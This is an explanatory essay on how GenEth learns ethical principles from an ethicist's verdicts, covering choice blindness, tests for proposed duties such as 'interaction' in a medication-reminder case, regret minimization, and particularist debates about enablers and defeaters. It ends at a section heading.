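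This effect is called choice blindness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* summarises the first experiment on it. People chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other one. They failed to notice 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and some explained their choice by pointing to features found only on the face they had rejected.

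The false explanations in the moral survey sounded genuine. Three raters who didn't know the participants' ratings read transcripts and estimated how strongly each speaker agreed with the statement. Their estimates correlated at 0.59 with the ratings when the statement was unchanged, and at 0.71 with the reversed position when the participant had accepted a reversal. So when an ethicist explains a pair of verdicts fluently and confidently, that is poor evidence that the difference the ethicist mentions produced them.

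The participants were passers-by, and no one has shown that ethicists are as easy to fool about cases they have studied. People may also invent reasons for a reversed answer without inventing them for their genuine answers. Hall and colleagues also consider the more charitable possibility that the participants were open to both sides of difficult questions and could sincerely argue for either.

According to Richards, ripple-down rules rest on the view that experts never explain how they reach a conclusion and only justify it in a particular context. A sound justification may well be enough for a single case, but GenEth turns the ethicist's reason into a duty and applies it to new cases, so the true cause of the verdict matters too. Suppose the ethicist challenged the refusal because that patient was rude, and mentioned infection only when GenEth prompted them for a difference. The duty to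 limit infection would still be sensible, but it would not predict the ethicist's verdict on the next rude patient, and nobody would have found out that rudeness was affecting the verdicts.

### How to word the question

The experiment by Hall and colleagues gives a reason to avoid relying on a person's explanation of an answer already on record. It is better to ask for a new verdict. Hall and colleagues did not compare ways of asking, so their experiment does not show which wording works best.

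| Question | What the ethicist has to provide |
|---|---|
| "Why did you judge these patients differently?" | An account of two past verdicts |
| "What does this patient's case involve that supports trying again, and the other's does not?" | A reason, but one that anyone can check against the descriptions |
| "If this patient's infection could not spread and nothing else changed, what should the doctor do?" | A verdict on a new case, which may contradict the reason |

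The first question tends to produce the kind of explanation that Hall and colleagues' participants gave so easily. The second, which is adapted from the law of precedent, is useful for collecting candidate differences. The third is the best protection against an invented reason. If the ethicist would still challenge the refusal of a patient who can't infect anyone, infection didn't separate the cases, even if that explanation sounded persuasive.

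The order of the questions also matters. An ethicist who has just cited infection may change the verdict on the altered case just to be consistent, so it is safer to collect the verdicts first. A colleague or a language model can list the differences between the two descriptions without seeing the original verdicts. The ethicist then judges versions of each case that change one of these differences at a time, mixed with unrelated cases, and only afterwards names the feature and fills in GenEth's form. If someone has already named a feature, a second ethicist who has not heard it can judge the altered cases.

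Each change needs testing in both directions, by making the contagious patient's infection harmless to others and the other patient's infection contagious. If only one of these changes reverses a verdict, the feature's effect probably depends on something else in the case, as the effect of the overseer's identity did when one patient had asked for secrecy. The next step is to change two differences together. A long list makes this a lot of work, since 12 differences give 12 single changes and 66 pairs for each case. The ethicist's guess can help decide what to try first.

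If no small change reverses a verdict, the ethicist can keep replacing details of one case with details from the other until the two descriptions are identical. If the ethicist still wants to treat the patients differently, there is no difference left to name, and the ethicist has to reconsider the verdicts.

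## Testing a proposed duty: the patient who does not respond

Interaction was the fourth duty added to the medication example, after harm, benefit and autonomy, and the only one that came from a contradictory pair. The ethicist named it in a final case, which we call case E. In it, a medicine would make the patient slightly more comfortable, but the patient does not respond to the reminder. The ethicist's verdict was to notify the overseer, who needs to know that the patient is not responding.

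The ethicist first gave case E the same scores as case B, in which a patient turns down a similar medicine and the machine should not notify. Case E's differentials for harm, benefit and autonomy are therefore (0, 2, −2), the opposite of case B's (0, −2, 2). The wider scale that worked for case C does not help here, because both medicines bring only a small benefit.

### The duty to maximise interaction

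The ethicist decided that interaction was absent in case E, and GenEth inferred a duty to maximise it. Notifying scored +1 on the new duty and not notifying scored −1, so case E became (0, 2, −2, 2). The ethicist scored case B on interaction too. The Andersons do not give those scores, but the principle they report fits case B if both actions get 0. According to that principle, one action is preferable to the other if it meets any of these conditions:

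- its differential on harm is at least 1
- its differential on interaction is at least 1
- its differential on benefit is at least 3
- its differentials are at least −1 on harm, −3 on benefit, −1 on autonomy and −1 on interaction

The second condition is new and covers case E. The last condition now has a bound on interaction because it would otherwise cover case E's mirror image, (0, −2, 2, −2).

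GenEth learned a powerful rule from a single case. The second condition puts no limit on any other duty, so notifying counts as preferable whenever a patient is silent, whatever the medicine does. GenEth would have learned an equally powerful rule from any spurious feature with the same scores in all four cases.

### Two repairs that need no new duty

The ethicist could have resolved the contradiction in other ways, such as by changing the autonomy scores in case E, which look doubtful. Unlike the patient in case B, who said no, the patient in case E said nothing, but the ethicist still gave notifying −1 on autonomy, as if silence were a refusal. If silence isn't a refusal, notifying doesn't go against any decision by the patient, and both actions score 0 on autonomy. Case E then becomes (0, 2, 0), which no longer conflicts with case B.

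The principle from cases A to C can't handle this new row. Its last condition required at least −1 on harm, −3 on benefit and −1 on autonomy. Both (0, 2, 0) and its mirror image, (0, −2, 0), meet those bounds, so each action would be preferable to the other. GenEth would have to learn a new principle, but it could do so with the old duties. For example, the following conditions fit all four cases:

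- at least 1 on harm
- at least 3 on benefit
- at least 1 on benefit and −1 on autonomy
- at least −1 on harm, −3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy

The third condition covers case E, and the fourth covers case B.

Silence can also mean that the patient has fainted or had a stroke, and an overseer who checks could prevent serious harm. On this view, notifying scores +1 on harm and not notifying scores −1. Even with the original autonomy scores, case E becomes (2, 2, −2), and the old principle gives the right answer because the differential on harm is at least 1. Neither the list of duties nor the principle has to change.

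This last repair is the smallest, since it corrects one score in one case. It also fits the ethicist's stated reason rather well. An overseer needs to know when a patient does not respond, mainly because the patient might be in trouble. Nobody knows whether there is any danger, but Anderson and Anderson treat probability as affecting a feature's value, so the chance of a collapse belongs in the score for harm.

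### Two cases that separate the repairs

All three repairs give the right verdict in case E, so it cannot show which is correct. The ethicist needs cases where their verdicts differ. Here are two, both involving a medicine with a small benefit. Each differential is the value for notifying minus the value for not notifying.

| Test case | New duty to maximise interaction | Silence is not a refusal | Silence may signal danger |
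|---|---|---|---|
| The patient announces a refusal, then ignores every further reminder | Notify (0, 2, −2, 2) | Do not notify (0, 2, −2) | Do not notify (0, 2, −2) |
| The patient is asleep, and a monitor shows that all is well | Notify (0, 2, −2, 2) | Notify (0, 2, 0) | Do not notify (0, 2, −2) |

The first patient has made a decision that explains the silence, so there is no particular reason to fear a collapse. Only the interaction duty still favours notifying. The sleeping patient is in no danger but has not made a decision.

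If the ethicist would notify the overseer about both patients, that supports the interaction duty. Notifying only about the sleeping patient supports the view that silence is not a refusal, and notifying about neither supports the danger explanation. If the ethicist would notify only about the patient who refused, all three repairs are wrong.

A wrong answer from any of the repairs creates a new contradictory pair. Suppose the ethicist says not to notify about the first patient. With the interaction duty, the case becomes (0, −2, 2, −2), the exact negative of case E. Likewise, a wrong answer for any entry in the table contradicts either case B or case E. Relearning alone could not resolve the contradiction, so the scores or the duties would have to change again.

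Not notifying seems better for the first patient, whose refusal is as clear as the one in case B. If ethicists agree, the interaction duty fails its first test. The sleeping patient is harder because the danger explanation gives "do not notify" only by keeping the original autonomy scores, under which sleep counts as refusal. An ethicist who corrects both autonomy and harm would score case E as (2, 2, 0) and the sleeping patient as (0, 2, 0). The old principle has no single answer for the sleeping patient's scores, so the ethicist's verdict would have to become a training case. That verdict would settle whether a little extra comfort justifies calling the overseer when the patient has expressed no wish.

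The Andersons' later work treats interaction in different ways. Their paper on healthcare agents lists it among the features of the medication reminder but includes no duty to maximise it, and the principle has only the three conditions from before case E. The paper also describes an imagined eldercare robot, ETHEL, which reminds a preoccupied resident for a second time to take a medicine. The resident ignores it. ETHEL explains why the medicine matters, still gets no answer and goes to find a nurse. The duty to prevent harm is enough to justify this, because the resident will soon be in much pain.

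Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, describe an eldercare robot with seven duties, one of which is to minimise non-interaction, so the duty remained in use after the case that prompted it. The robot also has a duty to prevent immobility, and its list of perceptions includes "refused medication" and "no interaction" as separate items. It can therefore record a refusal, a silence and a possible collapse separately, whereas the original scores for case E were the same for silence as for a refusal. In the one moment for which Anderson and colleagues work through the numbers, all six of the robot's possible actions score 0 on non-interaction, so the example doesn't show whether the duty ever affects which action the robot chooses.

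### Scoring the old cases again

A new duty may also apply to cases the ethicist entered earlier, so GenEth prompted the ethicist to score case A again for autonomy.

Without that step, GenEth could have fitted cases A and B with a single condition, at least −1 on harm and at least −1 on autonomy. But neither action meets that condition when the patient refuses and harm is at stake, as in case A. Notifying falls short on autonomy, and not notifying falls short on harm. The program would therefore have had no answer to the first case it received. A zero for a duty in an old case is safe only if someone has checked that the duty isn't involved.

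For interaction, the scores in case B determine whether the repair works. One scorer might reason that the patient in case B has replied, so interaction is not an issue and both actions get 0. Another might reason that notifying increases interaction because it brings a person to the patient's bedside. Notifying would then score +1 and not notifying −1 in case B as well as in case E. Case B would become (0, −2, 2, −2), case E would still be (0, 2, −2, 2), and the contradiction would return.

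The word "interaction" fits both readings. The ethicist needs a narrower definition for the repair to work, such as "restoring contact with a patient who has stopped responding". This definition is better, but it again raises the question of why lost contact matters if the patient is neither in danger nor being denied a choice.

Rescoring can also show how strong a duty is. In case E, notifying does better on interaction and benefit and worse on autonomy, so the ethicist cannot learn from this case what could outweigh interaction. That requires a case in which the right action does worse on the new duty. Such a case puts a negative number in the new column, and only a negative number can cause a new conflict. If the ethicist rescores twenty old cases and finds no negative numbers, the ethicist has not yet tested the new duty on a case that could count against it.

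### Deciding whether to keep the duty

A proposed duty needs some support besides the contradiction it removes, because an ethicist who adds one duty for every contradiction can keep any set of cases consistent. After ten contradictions there might be ten extra duties, each deciding one case. The principle would fit every case, but it would be little more than a list of past verdicts.

A proposed duty should also matter in cases other than the one that prompted it. GenEth lets users delete features, so the ethicist can remove the new one and see which conflicts return. Four cases give ten sums to check, counting each case added to itself. Without interaction, only the sum for B and E has no positive number.

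Autonomy does no better than interaction on this test. If the ethicist deletes autonomy and keeps interaction, the only conflict is case B with itself. Four cases are too few to give much support to any duty. Autonomy has more support because it also matters in treatment refusals and in the driving example, where the driver's autonomy is at stake. The ethicist should look for interaction in other dilemmas too. A driver who does not respond to a warning is an obvious candidate, although the lack of response is worrying mostly because of the danger.

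The duty should also pass a blind rescoring by a second expert. If one expert gives case B a 0 for interaction and the other finds a difference between the two actions, the experts are measuring different things, and averaging their scores would hide the problem.

The duty should then predict verdicts that the ethicist has not yet given. The only useful cases are those in which the principle gives different answers with and without the duty. In such cases, a feature unrelated to the verdicts would still be right about half the time, and its chance of getting five in a row right would be 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. But if the ethicist tests ten irrelevant candidates independently, the chance that at least one gets all five right is 27 per cent. With ten new verdicts for each candidate, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 1 per cent. Ideally, the ethicist should judge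 the cases before hearing which duties are being tested.

Finally, the definition must not pick out an individual, as Hare's universalizability requires. Leaving out the name is not enough, because "the patient in room 12 who was silent on Tuesday" also fits only one person. A simple check is to change the patient, room and day while keeping the rest of the case the same. If the score changes, the feature only labels the original case.

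A duty can pass all these tests and still be a bad one. Suppose the ethicist is harder on rude patients without realising it. Rudeness turns up in many cases and doesn't name any particular person, two experts could agree on how rude someone was, and a rudeness score would predict the ethicist's next verdict. The tests can show that a feature is real, repeatable and connected with the verdicts, but the ethicist still has to answer directly the moral question of whether a machine ought to take it into account.

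### What the Ethical Turing Test measured

Anderson and Anderson call their comparison of GenEth with five ethicists an "Ethical Turing Test", after Alan Turing's proposal for deciding whether a machine is intelligent. The machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicists'. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 agreed with GenEth's, and the 17 disagreements were on 11 of the 28 questions. The four ethicists from outside the project disagreed with GenEth three, three, four and seven times.

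GenEth's principle was built to fit the training cases, which make up about 60 per cent of the questions. When another ethicist agrees with the principle on those cases, this shows that they share a verdict with the ethicist who trained the program, but not that the program has the right duties. The agreement is still worth knowing about because the method depends heavily on consensus.

The remaining questions were new, which makes them a fairer test of whether a principle extends beyond its training. In one, a driver is slightly over the speed limit. In another, there is a bale of hay in the road and the driver starts to brake. But the researchers only collected verdicts and did not compare a principle that includes an added duty with one without it. All three repairs of case E would score the same on case E. To test interaction, the test would need cases like the two patients in the table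 above, where the repairs lead to different verdicts.

Anderson and Anderson suggest that agreement would improve if the questions reflected the ethical features more pointedly. It probably would, but the test would then be worse at revealing a gap in the list of duties, because an ethicist who reads only about harm, benefit and autonomy cannot react to anything else.

GenEth shares this problem with evaluations of moral reasoning in language models. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) reviews these evaluations and concludes that there is still no general method for identifying morally relevant features. The evaluations can therefore cover only the features that their designers anticipated.

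### Finding missing features from a model's errors

With enough data, researchers can look for missing features without waiting for a contradiction. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) did this in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, using about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should kill in an unavoidable accident. Each decision was between two groups of pedestrians.

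Their starting point was a simple model. It gave each type of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, a fixed value and added up the values on each side. It also penalised a side if saving it meant swerving or if its pedestrians were crossing illegally. The obvious way to improve such a model is to look at its biggest mistakes, but in a large dataset many of the biggest mistakes are noise. If f is the true pattern in people's choices, g is the model's prediction and y is what people did in the experiment, then on average

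(y − g)² = (f − g)² + noise variance.

The more dilemmas there are, the more likely it is that the largest gaps between y and g come from the noise.

The model's largest error came in a dilemma where a car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. The model predicted that 11.5 per cent of participants would choose to kill the people, but 99.4 per cent of the 649 participants appeared to have done so. In 44 closely similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26 per cent made that choice, so the result was almost certainly a fault in the data and needed no new feature to explain it. An ethicist with a surprising verdict can run the same check by judging several close variants of the case.

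Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on the same decisions and compared the simple model with the network instead of with the raw data. They call this scientific regret minimization, because it concentrates on errors that a better model could have avoided. The largest gaps were now in cases where a person was crossing illegally in front of the car and the alternative was to swerve and hit an animal that was crossing legally. In the top example, the simple model predicted that 70 per cent would kill the person, the network predicted 27 per cent, and the true figure was 30 per cent. In the simple model, the combined penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally had outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal.

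The researchers added a principle that favours people over animals, then one that favours the young over the old, and then others. After four rounds, the simple model's accuracy had risen from 75.6 to 76.8 per cent, the same as the network's. The gain is small, but a person can read and question the meaning of every feature in the final model.

They also tested some of their discoveries on more than 2,000 new participants, after registering their predictions in advance. For example, when the choice was between a human and a dog, participants were less likely to save the human if that person was a criminal. Participants also made allowances for children who crossed illegally, but less so when an adult was with them. Of 38 statistical comparisons, 36 came out as predicted. The interaction duty lacks this kind of evidence from new verdicts.

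The finding about criminals also shows the limits of such evidence. The pattern in people's choices held up with new participants, but few ethicists would want a car to act on it. The method finds the features that influence people's judgements, including those they would be ashamed to rely on.

The neural-network method also could not have found the missing feature in case E from GenEth's numbers. The network received a complete description of each dilemma, including every character and the crossing signal, and the new features were combinations of those details. Cases B and E have the same six scores, which contain no such details.

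The slowest part of the procedure is spotting what the errors have in common. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) call this the "method of staring" in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, and they gave the job to a language model. In their task, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, so the choices were not moral ones. They used Centaur, a model of human behaviour, to identify the choices that a simple theory should have predicted but didn't, and the language model rewrote the theory's code. Within five rounds, the best of the new theories fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur. They instructed the language model to return only code, without explanation, so a person would still have to work out what each revision meant.

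*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) automates the experiments too. Its system, AutoCog, designs an experiment for which two rival theories predict different results, recruits people online and revises the theory that does worse. This is the reasoning behind the two test patients, repeated in a loop. The task was again choosing between products. Over five rounds with 250 participants, the best theory's error fell from 0.093 to 0.0097. Jagadish and colleagues then confirmed one of the system's discoveries in a preregistered study with new participants.

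They also tested AutoCog on simulated choices generated by known rules. It recovered familiar strategies within five rounds but needed up to twenty to get close to the strangest ones, because the language models tended to propose theories that were already common. A similar system for ethics might take longer to suggest a consideration that nobody has written about than to suggest autonomy or harm.

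The closest application to moral judgement is COMETH, which Morlat, Nahon and colleagues describe in *Morality is Contextual* (2025). They built it from 101 people's reactions to 300 short scenarios. Participants could blame the person who acted, support them or stay neutral. When the same kind of action, such as killing to protect someone, gets clearly different reactions in different scenarios, COMETH sorts the scenarios into separate contexts. A language model then describes the features that the scenarios in each context share and the others lack. Using these features, COMETH matched the majority's reaction about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for language models that judged the scenarios directly.

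One of the scenarios reads, "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night." The features that COMETH recorded for it include "rural barn", "late at night" and "armed attacker", although the sentence mentions no weapon except the farmer's. Because COMETH groups scenarios by people's reactions before it looks for features, a description can match the group well and still be wrong about the case. Morlat and colleagues publish the features that drive each prediction, so a reader can at least catch a mistake like this one. In GenEth, whoever rescores the old cases has to catch such mistakes.

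## When the missing difference is not a duty

GenEth turns every difference an ethicist names into a feature that counts for or against an action. But some differences only affect whether something else counts, how much it counts, or in which direction.

Suppose Nora has promised her neighbour to drive his elderly mother to a card game on Saturday. Nora's sister then asks for help with painting, which would do slightly more good than the drive. An ethicist judges that Nora should keep her promise. A second case is the same, except that the neighbour got the promise by threatening to poison Nora's dog. The danger has passed, and the ethicist judges that Nora should help her sister.

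If a program has two duties, fidelity and beneficence, driving scores (+1, −1) and painting scores (−1, +1) in both cases. Subtracting the other action's scores from the preferred action's gives (2, −2) for the free promise and (−2, 2) for the coerced one. These add up to (0, 0), so the cases are a contradictory pair. The relevant difference between them is the threat.

### Why duress is not another duty

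The philosopher Jonathan Dancy is the leading defender of moral particularism, the view that morality does not depend on general principles. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he considers how someone might reason about a promise: I promised to do it, I didn't promise under duress, I am able to do it, and there is no greater reason not to, so I do it. Only the promise is a reason for the action. The absence of duress is an enabler, a condition that must hold for the promise to count as a reason. Duress is a disabler, which stops the promise from counting as one.

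If the ethicist answers GenEth's prompt with "duress", the likely result is a duty to minimise duress. The ethicist must then score driving and painting on that duty. The threat is in the past and neither action can undo it, so both should get the same score, which makes the differential 0.

| | Fidelity | Beneficence | Duress, scored equally for both actions | Duress, scored against driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
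| Free promise (drive) | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Coerced promise (paint) | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If driving and painting get the same score on the new duty, the contradiction remains. Adding any other background fact that is the same whichever action Nora chooses would not remove it either. To remove the contradiction, the ethicist has to score driving −1 and painting +1, even though painting can't reduce the duress.

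That gets both cases right for the wrong reason. One principle that fits them is to prefer an action if its differential on duress is at least 1, or if its differentials on fidelity and duress are both at least −1. Suppose the neighbour's mother needs a lift to hospital and Nora's sister needs nothing. Nora should drive, even though the promise doesn't bind her, because the lift would do a lot of good. But driving has differentials of 2 on fidelity, 2 on beneficence and −2 on duress, so under this principle Nora should stay at home. If the ethicist added this case, the program could learn a better principle, but it would still treat an old threat as a reason against helping someone. The general test would not expose the mistake, because the three cases do not conflict.

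Keeping a coerced promise may reward the neighbour and encourage more threats, so the two actions do differ on a real duty, the duty not to reward threats. The ethicist can check whether this duty explains the verdict by imagining that the neighbour has since died. If Nora still has no obligation to keep the promise, the duty does not explain the verdict.

It also helps to ask what Nora would owe afterwards. Brad Hooker (1999; not the Hooker of Hooker and Kim) notes in *Moral Particularism* that someone who rightly breaks a promise for the sake of a more pressing responsibility still owes at least an apology. Nora would owe one if she broke the free promise so that she could take her sister to hospital, but not if she ignored the coerced one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* has a similar example, a bluffing game whose rules permit lying. A player who lies has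 no duty to outweigh, so owes no apology. GenEth records only which action is better, so it can't distinguish a duty that was outweighed from one that never applied.

### Reasons that change strength or direction

Dancy's main argument for particularism is holism about reasons, the view that a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates this with a funny remark. The humour is a reason to make the remark if the audience will appreciate it, so a receptive audience is an enabler. If the remark is also offensive, the humour may be no reason to make it. If the mood is too sombre, the humour is a stronger reason than usual, so the mood is an intensifier, while an attenuator weakens a reason.

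We could put this in numbers by multiplying a duty's differential by a factor that depends on the context, though Dancy doesn't propose this. The factor is normally 1. A disabler makes it 0, an intensifier raises it above 1, an attenuator puts it between 0 and 1, and a reversal makes it negative. With a factor of 0 for fidelity, the coerced promise becomes (0, 2), which no longer conflicts with (2, −2).

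GenEth's lower bounds have a similar effect when one duty affects another. In the driving principle, keeping to the speed limit can justify taking control only if the differential on harm to people is at least −1. If the driver is rushing a passenger to hospital, taking control has a differential of 2 on speed but −2 on harm, so keeping to the speed limit no longer justifies it. A duty's importance can therefore vary from case to case, but its direction can't, because there are no upper bounds.

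Hooker discusses Dancy's example of people who enjoy watching hangings, whose pleasure makes the hanging worse. Suppose an execution will take place either in private or before a crowd that would enjoy it, and nothing else differs. The ethicist prefers the private one. If the only duty is to maximise pleasure, the differential is −2, so GenEth rejects the case, as it rejected case B before the ethicist named autonomy.

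### What a matched pair can show

Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. In 1975, James Rachels made such a contrast argument about killing and letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches, ready to push him back under. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

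Shelly Kagan, in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), objected that this inference relies on the hidden assumption that if a factor matters at all, it must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. The assumption would be reasonable if each factor added a fixed amount to the total, whatever the other factors. But factors may combine in other ways. Suppose, for illustration, that we find how wrong an act is by multiplying a number for the act by a number for the victim.

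| | Innocent victim (3) | Attacker, in self-defence (0) |
|---|---|---|
| Killing (2) | 6 | 0 |
| Letting die (1) | 3 | 0 |

Someone who compared only the two acts of self-defence would conclude that killing is no worse than letting die, and someone who compared only the acts against innocent people would conclude that it is twice as bad. Neither conclusion holds in every case. The malice in Rachels's example could likewise hide a difference between killing and letting die. Kagan's objection shows only that one matched pair can't settle whether killing is worse. Väyrynen adds in *Reasons and Moral Principles* that philosophers still poorly understand how moral considerations combine.

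GenEth avoids the additive assumption because it does not add up its duties, but what it learns still depends on which pairs of cases it is given. If none of its listed duties distinguishes killing from letting die, Smith's and Jones's cases can have the same profile and the same verdict, so the program will not prompt for a new duty. Suppose instead that a doctor can save five patients either by giving them a drug that a sixth needs or by killing the sixth for organs. An ethicist who accepts only the first option has given opposite verdicts on cases with the same profile, and may well resolve the contradiction by adding a duty not to kill.

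The same caution applies to changing one detail of a case at a time, the method recommended earlier for finding the difference between two patients. If the verdict changes when the infection becomes harmless, the infection matters in that case, but this doesn't show how much it matters in others.

### Building the condition into the feature

Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, have a simple answer to Nora's case. Hooker's principle is that keeping a promise always counts in favour of an action if the promise is morally permissible and was made without coercion or deception. If GenEth's fidelity duty covers only such promises, both actions score 0 on it in the coerced case, and the differentials become (0, 2). The contradiction then disappears without a new duty, and beneficence alone favours the lift to hospital. The suggestion that silence is not a refusal repaired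 case E in the same way, by making autonomy irrelevant.

The hangings need two features, innocent pleasure and sadistic pleasure, with a duty to maximise the first and minimise the second. However, sadistic pleasure is not the only exception. In *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002), Garrett Cullity points out that people can also enjoy destruction that harms nobody, and that the only short way to cover every exception seems to be a moral term such as "innocuous".

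The definition then requires a moral judgement from whoever does the scoring. Hooker warns against counting every weak bargaining position as coercion, since poorer or weaker people could not then make promises that others could rely on. "Permissible" is no easier to define. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, gives the example of a man who promises to take his daughter to a parade. A stranger could not properly make the girl the same promise without asking her parents. Väyrynen notes that "murder is wrong" is uninformative if "murder" means wrongful killing. A duty to keep "binding" promises would be uninformative in the same way if "binding" promises were defined as those one ought to keep.

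Hooker also rejects Dancy's distinction between reasons and enablers. Dancy compares reasons for action with reasons for belief. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but if I think I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Hooker replies that the full reason is normally that the thing looks red and I believe conditions are standard. We leave out the second part because everyone takes it for granted. In a later paper, Hooker calls the distinction unnecessary and argues that it would not lead to particularism even if it were sound.

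The drawback, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Price, is that a reason that includes all its conditions may hardly ever occur twice. But Hooker's last point seems right. Richard Holton, the other contributor to the 2002 pair, supports it with the example of a compost heap. Adding alkaline material helps a heap that is too acidic and harms one that is already alkaline, yet a few principles about worms' needs cover both cases. In GenEth's terms, "alkalinity" would be a bad feature because more of it sometimes helps and sometimes harms, while "closeness to the ideal acidity" would be a good one. Particularists must also claim that there are too many conditions for any finite list.

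For Nora's case, Hooker's method and Dancy's give the same numbers because both exclude fidelity. Redefining the feature is the better repair for GenEth because it needs no change to the program. It works as long as the ethicist can state the conditions and a second scorer can apply them.

### Rules with exceptions

Conditions can also go into the rules. John Horty, whose work on precedent came up earlier, treats reasons as default rules in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007). A default rule supports a conclusion unless something defeats it, and one rule can take another out of consideration. For Nora, the rules might be:

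- **Promise:** do what you promised.
- **Good:** do whatever does more good, unless the promise rule says otherwise.
- **Duress:** if someone forced the promise from you, ignore the promise rule.

If Nora promised freely, she should drive to the card game under the promise rule. If she was coerced, only the rule about doing good remains, so she should help her sister paint, or drive if the neighbour's mother needs to get to hospital. The duress rule never favours painting or driving, so it avoids the mistake of treating duress as a duty. It can also have exceptions. For instance, another rule could cancel it if Nora freely repeated the promise after the danger had passed. To learn this, GenEth would need a new kind of principle and cases that record background facts as well as differentials.

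Holton deals with exceptions by adding a clause to each principle. "If this is a killing, you shouldn't do it" has counterexamples, such as self-defence. Holton's version is "If this is a killing, *and that's it*, you shouldn't do it", where "that's it" means that no further fact and principle override those already mentioned. If the killing is in self-defence, the principle is still true, but "that's it" is false, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

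Holton uses the clause to defend "principled particularism", the view that every correct verdict follows from some finite set of true principles, but no single finite set gives all the verdicts, much as no finite set of axioms proves every truth of arithmetic. A critic could object that any fact, such as that grass is green, could be added to a principle to make a more specific one that overrides it. Holton answers that a moral principle cannot contain a redundant clause, though he leaves the details open. The same restriction would rule out a duty concerning patients who wear aftershave.

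Applying GenEth's principle always requires a "that's it" clause, the assumption that the scores include everything relevant. If a contradictory pair has correct verdicts and scores, that assumption is false in at least one of the two cases. Holton's clause explains how the old principle can survive this, but it doesn't help the ethicist find what was missing. Holton accepts that principles of this kind are better for justifying verdicts than for discovering them, which is a serious limitation for a machine that has to act.

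### Jack, Jill and a neural network

Dancy suggested in 1999 that artificial neural networks might show how people can learn right from wrong without principles. Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, tried this. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, reports that Guarini trained a network on 22 short cases. For example, Jack killing Jill was permissible if it saved innocent lives, but not if it made Jack a lot of money. The network did fairly well on 38 further cases, but it could pick up a bias towards one sex if the training cases did not treat Jack and Jill alike.

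Guarini concluded that a system might classify cases without principles, but that reclassifying them was more problematic. A person who has given similar cases opposite verdicts can look for a relevant difference and, if there isn't one, change one of the verdicts. Guarini's network could not do this because it could not give a reason for its classifications. GenEth leaves this step to the ethicist, but it detects when the step is needed.

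Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, looked inside a later version of the network. It reads a case phrase by phrase, starting with who did what to whom, followed by any motives and consequences. Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. All 37 cases of killing to escape an imposed burden came out impermissible, and all 37 cases of letting someone die for the same reason came out permissible. Yet killing out of revenge and letting die out of revenge were both impermissible. As Kagan's argument would lead one to expect, the difference between killing and letting die changed the answer in one pair and not in the other. (The network has only two answers, so it can't show whether one act of revenge is worse.)

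Guarini also replaced the action with a blank, leaving only freedom from an imposed burden. The network classified this case as permissible, but it classified a case that mentioned killing without a motive or consequence as impermissible. Guarini infers that freedom from the burden counts toward permissibility, that killing counts against it, and that killing outweighs the other factor when both are present. The network therefore seems to follow standards that fix whether a factor counts for or against an action, but not how much it counts. GenEth's duties work the same way.

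This is some evidence against the most extreme holism, the view that a combination of factors counts only as an indivisible whole. It is weak evidence about morality, because Guarini chose the phrases and the correct answers for training. The network is also no better than GenEth at finding a factor that is missing from its input.

Guarini's account allows for conditions that change a factor's strength. Planning makes killing worse when bank robbers decide in advance to shoot tellers who offer no resistance. It may make killing less bad when an army fighting in self-defence plans how to stay within the laws of war. A duty to minimise planning would therefore give the wrong result for the army, even though it fits the robbers' case.

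### Time and probability

Anderson and Anderson keep time and probability, which they call "meta-features", out of the list of duties and leave them to the parts of a system that calculate each feature's current value. This is sensible for time because the harm from a missed dose grows as the hours pass, so a robot can update its score for harm without a duty about lateness.

Probability is harder to fit into one whole number. Suppose one patient refuses a medicine certain to bring a small benefit, worth 1 degree. Another refuses a medicine with an even chance of a considerable benefit, worth 2 degrees, or no benefit. Both average 1 degree, so the profiles are the same. An ethicist might still want the machine to notify the overseer only about the second patient, because someone could examine that patient and find out whether the medicine would work. Rounding can also hide a rare danger.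 A 1 per cent chance of severe harm, at −2, averages −0.02, which rounds to 0, the score for no danger.

The scorer could give the danger −1 to be safe, but a minor harm that is sure to happen gets the same score. Any rule for turning chances into degrees has to settle how cautious the machine should be, which is a moral question. If the rule is not part of the principle, the ethicist may never get to judge it.

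The Andersons could treat duress as a meta-feature too, since it changes the value of fidelity. This would give the right numbers but lose part of the explanation. The Andersons want a machine to justify an action by citing the clauses of its principle and the cases behind them. For Nora's coerced promise, the clause would include the good that painting does but not the threat, which is why the promise doesn't count. A system that handles conditions this way should therefore record them alongside the scores.

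Anderson and Anderson also consider attaching probabilities to the clauses themselves, perhaps according to how large a majority of ethicists agreed on the training cases. A clause based on a three-to-two vote would then be less certain than one based on a unanimous verdict. Uncertainty about what is right calls for a different response from uncertainty about a medicine, because examining the patient may show whether the medicine will work but won't settle a disagreement among ethicists.

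## What repeated revision shows about lists of duties

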